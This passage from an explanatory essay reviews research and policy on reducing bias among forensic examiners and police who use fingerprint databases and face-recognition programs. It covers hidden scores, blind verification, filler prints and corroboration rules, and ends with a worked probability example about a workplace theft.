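A more linear approach addresses one of the mistakes in the Brandon Mayfield case, where Terry Green reinterpreted the crime-scene print after seeing Mayfield's. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory adopted this approach at least partly because of the official findings about Green's circular reasoning.

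An expanded version applies to other kinds of evidence. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet that rates each item by its power to bias, its objectivity and its relevance. On its five-point scale for biasing power, a fingerprint database's rankings and other output score 4, and a suspect's confession scores 5. The examiner should never hear of the confession, because it is irrelevant to whether two prints match, but could see the database output later because it has some relevance. These scores are the researchers' judgements, based on earlier experiments, and another laboratory might rate the same items differently.

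The strongest direct test of changing the order had discouraging results. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, mostly without experience of risk assessment, to score a fictitious sex offender on a standard scale. The correct score indicated a below-average risk of reoffending. Participants then decided whether to follow the score in their own assessment. Some also read facts that the scale did not use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Among those who never saw these facts, 48% departed from the score, almost always by rating the risk higher. Among those who saw them, 76% departed from the score if they read the facts before scoring him and 72% if they read them afterwards.

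Withholding the facts therefore helped, but delaying them did not. Critics who favour unmasking objected that the procedure calls for excluding irrelevant facts altogether. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance on which facts to consider, so they probably often use irrelevant ones. That is a good reply for psychologists, but it doesn't extend to fingerprint examiners, who have no need for facts such as whether a suspect showed remorse.

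Two other studies also found that changing the order of information did not prevent bias. In *Blind to the Truth?*, 467 people rated a victim's statement on four criteria and then judged its credibility. Background information did not change their ratings but strongly biased their final judgement, whether they read it before or after rating. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* found that people revised their conclusions from an autopsy to fit the contextual information, regardless of the order. In both studies, participants learned the biasing information before making their final decision. Controlling the order may work better if the examiner's first conclusion is recorded and kept on file.

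None of these experiments tested automation bias. In the first, people wrongly overrode a valid score instead of following a false one. The experiments do show that a powerful fact can change a judgement even when it arrives late, and a machine's result may well be such a fact.

### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Some fingerprint specialists want laboratories to remove similarity scores and shuffle candidate lists, so that examiners can't favour the program's top-ranked candidate. Stewart and Kukucka propose the same for face searches. They also suggest showing faces one at a time, because a person who sees them together may choose whichever looks most similar.

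The evidence for shuffling is mixed. In Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, fingerprint examiners spent longer on a true match when it was at the top of the list, and they made most of their false identifications near the top. But the true match's position had no clear effect on how often they missed it. Passport staff made many mistakes even with shuffled faces. Shuffling can stop an examiner from trusting the order, but lookalikes are still just as hard to tell apart. It also takes longer. An examiner who stops at the first match needs only one comparison when the program ranks the true match first, but an average of 10.5 when a list of 20 is shuffled.

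A more serious objection is that hiding a valid score discards information. Suppose the odds that a candidate is the culprit are 1 to 100 before anyone considers the score or compares the faces. A score this high is 20 times as likely for the culprit as for someone else, and a match declared by an examiner who hasn't seen the score is 10 times as likely. If the examiner declares a match and never sees the score, the odds become 10 to 100, or a probability of 9%. If the examiner declares a match and then sees the score, the two factors multiply, giving odds of 200 to 100, or 67%.

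Suppose instead that the examiner sees the score first and merely repeats it. The verdict then adds no information, and the probability is only 17%. The file will still contain a high score and an expert's match, so a detective who treats them as separate evidence will believe the probability is 67%. Hiding the score until the examiner has decided prevents this loss of information. Even then, 67% is a best case, because people and programs tend to make mistakes on the same faces.

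Stewart and Kukucka accept this late reveal as an alternative to hiding the score permanently, provided that the examiner documents any change of mind. A report might then read "inconclusive before the score, match after it". A judge would learn much more from this than from "match" alone. However, the experiments on order suggest that the late score will still influence some examiners.

### Blind verification

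A second examiner who doesn't know the first result can catch the first examiner's mistakes. Two independent examiners who each accept 1% of non-matching prints will both make a false match in 1 of 10,000 comparisons of non-matching prints. But if knowing the first result leads the second examiner to approve half of the first examiner's false matches, the rate rises to 1 in 200.

There is good evidence that a colleague's opinion can influence an expert's judgment. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies that found this effect in fingerprint, handwriting and ballistics experts. These studies show that knowing the first result is harmful, which is a strong argument for blinding, but they don't measure how many errors blinding would prevent in a working laboratory.

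A laboratory also has to hide the first examiner's result from the second. If it sends only matches for verification, the second examiner can tell what the first decided from receiving the file. The laboratory would have to include some exclusions and inconclusive results, which means more work. The second examiner should also not see the program's score at first, because two examiners who have seen the same score may make the same mistake even if they never confer.

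### Known-innocent candidates and planted errors

A face search returns a list on which everyone is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously wrong. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who can't be guilty because they died before the crime. If an examiner picks one of them, the laboratory knows immediately that the examiner made a mistake.

Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested the idea with fingerprints. In their first experiment, 347 students compared a crime-scene print either with the suspect's print alone or with the suspect's print and three known-innocent ones, called fillers. The students given fillers did not know which print was the suspect's.

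| | Suspect's print alone | Suspect's print with three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Chose a filler when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% |
| Chose a filler when the suspect was guilty | – | 40.8% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects mainly because many mistaken matches were to fillers instead. When no print matched, students chose one in 73% of trials with fillers, about twice the rate without them. A match to the suspect became somewhat more trustworthy with fillers. If half of the suspects are guilty, the chance that a matched suspect is guilty rises from 65% to 74%. But students also missed far more guilty suspects, and a finding of no match became weaker evidence of innocence.

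Learning about mistakes made students more overconfident, both in this experiment and in a second one with forensic science students, although Rath and colleagues had hoped it would make them less so. The comparison with four prints is harder, and people tend to be more overconfident about hard tasks. A programming error also made the instructions for rating confidence differ slightly between the two groups in the first experiment.

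*The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* tested 43 experienced examiners, who were more cautious with fillers, making fewer correct identifications and calling more comparisons inconclusive. Errors were rare, but the fillers occasionally exposed one that would otherwise have stayed hidden. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* suggests using fillers only when a second person verifies a match, which would save work. In its experiments with novices, fillers reduced the influence of suggestive case information.

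When a face search produces a candidate, the fillers shown with him would have to resemble the culprit about as closely as he does. The program picked him from thousands or millions of faces because he looks like the culprit, so he would stand out among three ordinary faces.

A laboratory can also plant whole test cases among real ones. Dror and Wertheim showed that this is practical by slipping prepared candidate lists into fingerprint examiners' normal work. Planted cases would give a police force known right answers, which it usually lacks, and might keep examiners alert by making false matches less rare. But measuring a low error rate takes many planted cases. If an examiner accepts none of 100 planted false matches, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.2%, about what examiners achieved in the recent FBI test, would take roughly 1,500 planted false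 matches with none accepted. A laboratory could pool its examiners' results to reach that number, but one careless examiner might then go unnoticed.

### Training, warnings and accountability

Training people to match faces has small and inconsistent benefits, according to research that Stewart and Kukucka cite. They found only one study that compared experts' and novices' susceptibility to bias in forensic work. In that study, misleading information affected experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it affected students. Experience can improve accuracy only when people learn which of their decisions were wrong, and investigators seldom find out.

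Telling people to ignore something doesn't reliably work either. Oberlader and Verschuere cite an analysis of 48 results from 8,474 people, in which inadmissible evidence still influenced jurors who had been told to disregard it. In the flight simulator, teaching students about specific kinds of error worked better than a general instruction to verify. Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect.

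Basic instruction is still worthwhile because some users don't know that the machine can be wrong. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to catch suspected shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company did not warn staff about false alerts, and that staff followed customers, searched them or called the police on them because of an alert alone. Better training could have prevented some of this, although regulators also faulted the company for poor images and a lack of testing.

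### Treating a match as only a lead

Police policies often describe a face match as a lead that can't justify an arrest. New York's rules go further than most. A specialist unit receives each picture, can reject a poor one, reviews the matches and keeps records. Such a unit would have had good reason to reject the picture of a half-hidden face that led police to Christopher Gatlin.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search. The victim picked him from a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. The line-up seems to have supplied the evidence that the rules required in addition to the face match, but the program had selected him because he resembled the suspect. His height and weight were better evidence because they did not depend on his face.

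Orlando's policy has a similar gap. According to the advocacy group Right on Crime, any police action there must rest on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search. Police put a decades-old mug shot of Beau Burgess in a line-up and a hotel employee picked him, but his timecard showed he had been at work 70 miles away. An officer could also meet this rule by comparing two photographs, as the Fargo detective did with Angela Lipps.

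In 2024, Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest. The city now requires corroborating evidence before police put a person found by face recognition in a line-up. This rule is better because it applies before the witness sees the lookalike. If police near St Louis had followed it, they would not have shown Michael Feldman Gatlin's photograph. Two Florida bills in 2026 would have created a similar requirement, but neither received a hearing.

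Police will lose some correct leads under this rule. A victim who could correctly identify her attacker won't see his photograph if detectives can find nothing else against him. The rule also wouldn't have helped Lipps, whom police arrested without a line-up. It needs a second rule that an officer's own visual comparison doesn't count as corroboration.

A strict policy is also weak evidence of what officers do. The Washington Post found 15 departments making arrests without independent evidence, and most of them were breaking their own rules. In another case, a surveillance picture was too poor to search, so a detective searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect looked like. Orlando police at first denied using face recognition to find Burgess, but an internal investigation later found that they had.

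Outsiders would need to know how many searches Detroit's officers run, how many line-ups follow and what evidence officers had before each line-up to judge whether they comply. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that agencies publish figures on searches, arrests and mistaken identifications, and suggests excluding evidence when police break the procedure. Publishing the figures would make violations easier to find, and excluding the evidence would give detectives a reason to follow the procedure.

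### One suspect, step by step

In the office case, a colleague could receive the eye-tracking report on the employee and tell the investigator only that a result exists. Before seeing it, the investigator would write down what the other evidence shows and how likely it seems that the employee took the cash. If that evidence doesn't distinguish her from the other 39 members of staff, the estimate should be one in 40, or 2.5%.

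The investigator then collects the evidence that the test can't influence, starting with the most objective. *Biased and Biasing* recommends that detectives watch camera recordings before they read witness statements. Here, the investigator should immediately request the door records and any video for everyone who could have reached the cash, because the system may delete them. An investigator who requests only the employee's records can't find anything suspicious about anyone else.

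Meanwhile, the colleague checks the quality of the test without revealing the verdict. The operator should supply the tracking error measured on this employee, the share of the expected data that was usable, and how many times she took the test. The colleague also needs to know whether she reads well and which other offence was used for comparison. They should agree beforehand what would make the test unusable. Otherwise, they may find a fault in a result that clears her and overlook the same fault in one that doesn't.

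If the recording passes, the investigator opens the report and sees "deceptive, 94%". Adjusting that figure for a base rate of one in forty gives a probability of guilt of about 29%, provided that the formula applies to the person tested. The investigator records the new figure and the reason for the change.

The next evidence should be independent of the test, so it should not come from anything that could also make an innocent person fail. An innocent employee's fear of losing her job could affect both her eyes and her behaviour in an interview, so looking nervous adds little evidence. A polygraph could be wrong for the same reason. The table starts from 29% and uses invented rates to show the difference independence makes.

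| New evidence | How often if she is guilty | How often if she is innocent but failed | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She looks nervous in an interview | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| She made an unexplained deposit matching the missing sum | 30% | 1% | 92% |
| Door records show that she left before the theft | 2% | 50% | 2% |

Her colleagues should not learn the result before they give their statements. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes studies in which eyewitnesses changed their line-up choices after hearing that a suspect had confessed, and others withdrew support for an innocent suspect's alibi. News of a failed deception test could plausibly have the same effect. A colleague who remembers seeing her leave at five might begin to doubt it, and the investigator would then treat that doubt as a second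 piece of evidence, even though the test result had caused it.

If the door records clear her, the investigator should drop the lead, however high the score. If the records are inconclusive, she remains one possible suspect, and the score alone does not justify an accusation. The investigator should also check the staff who passed the test, including the colleague whose bank deposits nobody had examined.
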